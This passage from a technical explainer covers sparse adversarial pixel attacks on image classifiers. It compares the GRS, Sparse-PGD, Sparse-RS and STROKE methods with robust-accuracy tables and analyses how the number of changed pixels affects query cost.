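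Suppose a grey pixel starts at black, and raising it by v changes the margin by −0.5v + v². The slope at the start is −0.5 and λ is 2. Raising the pixel by 0.03 lowers the margin by 0.0141, close to the 0.015 predicted from the slope. Raising it to white (v = 1) increases the margin by 0.5 instead of lowering it by the predicted 0.5, so the error is 1, the largest the lemma allows.

The same calculation shows why gradients work better under a small ℓ∞ limit. Increasing the change in every channel from 8/255 to 1 multiplies the predicted effect by about 32 but the error bound by about 1,000. A pixel is certain to help only if its predicted reduction is larger than λC/2. Because λ is unknown for a real network, the paper measures how well predictions match true changes. On five ImageNet networks, the correlation for newly added pixels ranged from −0.21 to 0.04. On one of them, a defended ResNet-18,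 the 0.1% of pixels with the best predictions were predicted to lower the margin by 0.074 on average but raised it by 0.020.

#### How GRS works

At each step, GRS does the following:

1. It computes the gradient at the current image and predicts the benefit of adding each unchanged pixel and the cost of restoring each changed one.
2. It draws pixels to add and remove at random, favouring those with better predictions.
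3. It gives each new pixel the extreme colour suggested by the signs of its slopes.
4. It measures the true margin and keeps the swap only if the margin has fallen.

GRS follows the predictions more closely when removing pixels, because those predictions are often more reliable. A pixel whose prediction is two standard deviations better than another's is 1.6 times as likely to be chosen when GRS adds pixels, and 7.4 times as likely when it removes them. GRS also avoids proposing the same pixel twice until it accepts a swap.

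Sparse-PGD turns the choice of pixels into continuous weights and takes gradient steps on the weights and the colours. It accepts every step, even if the loss gets worse. These are some of the robust accuracies after 10,000 steps, where a lower figure means a stronger attack:

| Network | k | Sparse-PGD, better version | Sparse-RS | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ∞ attacks (Gowal) | 20 | 9.4% | 7.2% | 4.6% |
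| CIFAR-10, trained against ℓ2 attacks (Sehwag) | 20 | 5.8% | 10.9% | 6.4% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against sparse attacks (sTRADES) | 20 | 80.5% | 61.4% | 58.0% |
| ImageNet, undefended ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7% | 5.3% | 3.3% |
| ImageNet, defended XCiT transformer | 50 | 30.5% | 40.3% | 26.4% |

GRS was at least as strong as Sparse-RS in all 18 settings, and at least as strong as the better Sparse-PGD version everywhere except on the ℓ2-trained Sehwag network. But each GRS step takes as much compute as three Sparse-RS queries, and the comparison did not include a Sparse-RS run with 30,000 queries to match the compute.

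The rule for deciding which swaps to keep had the largest effect. When GRS accepted every proposed swap instead, the attack failed on 9 to 29 percentage points more of the images. The rule doesn't require gradients, so a black-box attacker can also use it, as Sparse-RS does, but without gradients to guide the choice of pixels and colours.

### Whether a smaller k makes the search cheaper

A simplified model from the same paper shows how k affects the search. Suppose an image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of them are helpful, and the attack succeeds once its set contains any ten of those 50. The attacker swaps one random pixel at a time and keeps each improvement. When the set contains j helpful pixels, the average wait for the next improvement is

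k(1,024 − k)/((k − j)(50 − j)).

The last column below is the sum of these waits from j = 0 to 9. The third column is the chance that a randomly chosen set succeeds immediately.

| k | Possible sets | Share that succeed | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁴ | 687 |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 4 × 10⁻⁹ | 300 |
| 40 | 1 × 10⁷² | 9 × 10⁻⁶ | 248 |

The number of possible pixel sets has little effect on the speed of the search, because the search never goes through them all. A small set slows the search because a random swap is more likely to remove a helpful pixel. If k, the number of changed pixels, is 10 and the attacker has found nine helpful ones, a random swap removes the one useless pixel only a tenth of the time. With k = 40 and the same nine found, 31 pixels are useless, so most removals do no harm. Doubling k from 20 to 40 speeds up the search much less than doubling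 it from 10 to 20, because at k = 20 the attacker already spends most of the time looking for helpful pixels to add.

Sparse-RS shows the same pattern on ImageNet. Raising k from 50 to 150 increased the number of possible pixel sets from about 10¹⁷⁰ to 10⁴⁴² but reduced the mean number of queries by 77% on VGG-16-BN and 69% on ResNet-50. The medians fell by about as much, so the reduction did not come only from the few hardest images. With a fixed limit of 10,000 queries, the attack also fails more often when k is smaller. On the ℓ∞-trained Gowal network, 1.0% of images survived Sparse-RS with k = 30, 11.4% with k = 15 and 45.5% with k = 5.

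Attacks that draw shapes on the image also usually need fewer queries when they can cover more of it. In *STROKE*, Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) add thin coloured rectangles and then try to replace them with better ones. On ResNet-50 with a limit of 10,000 queries, raising the nominal area from 1% to 2% of the image reduced the mean number of queries from 1,469 to 796, counting each failure as 10,000. On the ViT-B/16 transformer, however, the mean rose slightly, from 1,106 to 1,131. The 2% setting also used wider rectangles, so the shape of the changes differed as well as the number of changed pixels.

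Restricting where an attack can place pixels may increase the number of queries more than reducing the number of pixels does. Croce and colleagues also attacked ResNet-50 with a single 20-by-20 patch, choosing both its position and its colours. Although the patch covers 400 pixels, this attack succeeded on only 79.5% of images and averaged 2,808 queries, more than twice as many as Sparse-RS needed with 50 pixels placed anywhere in the image.
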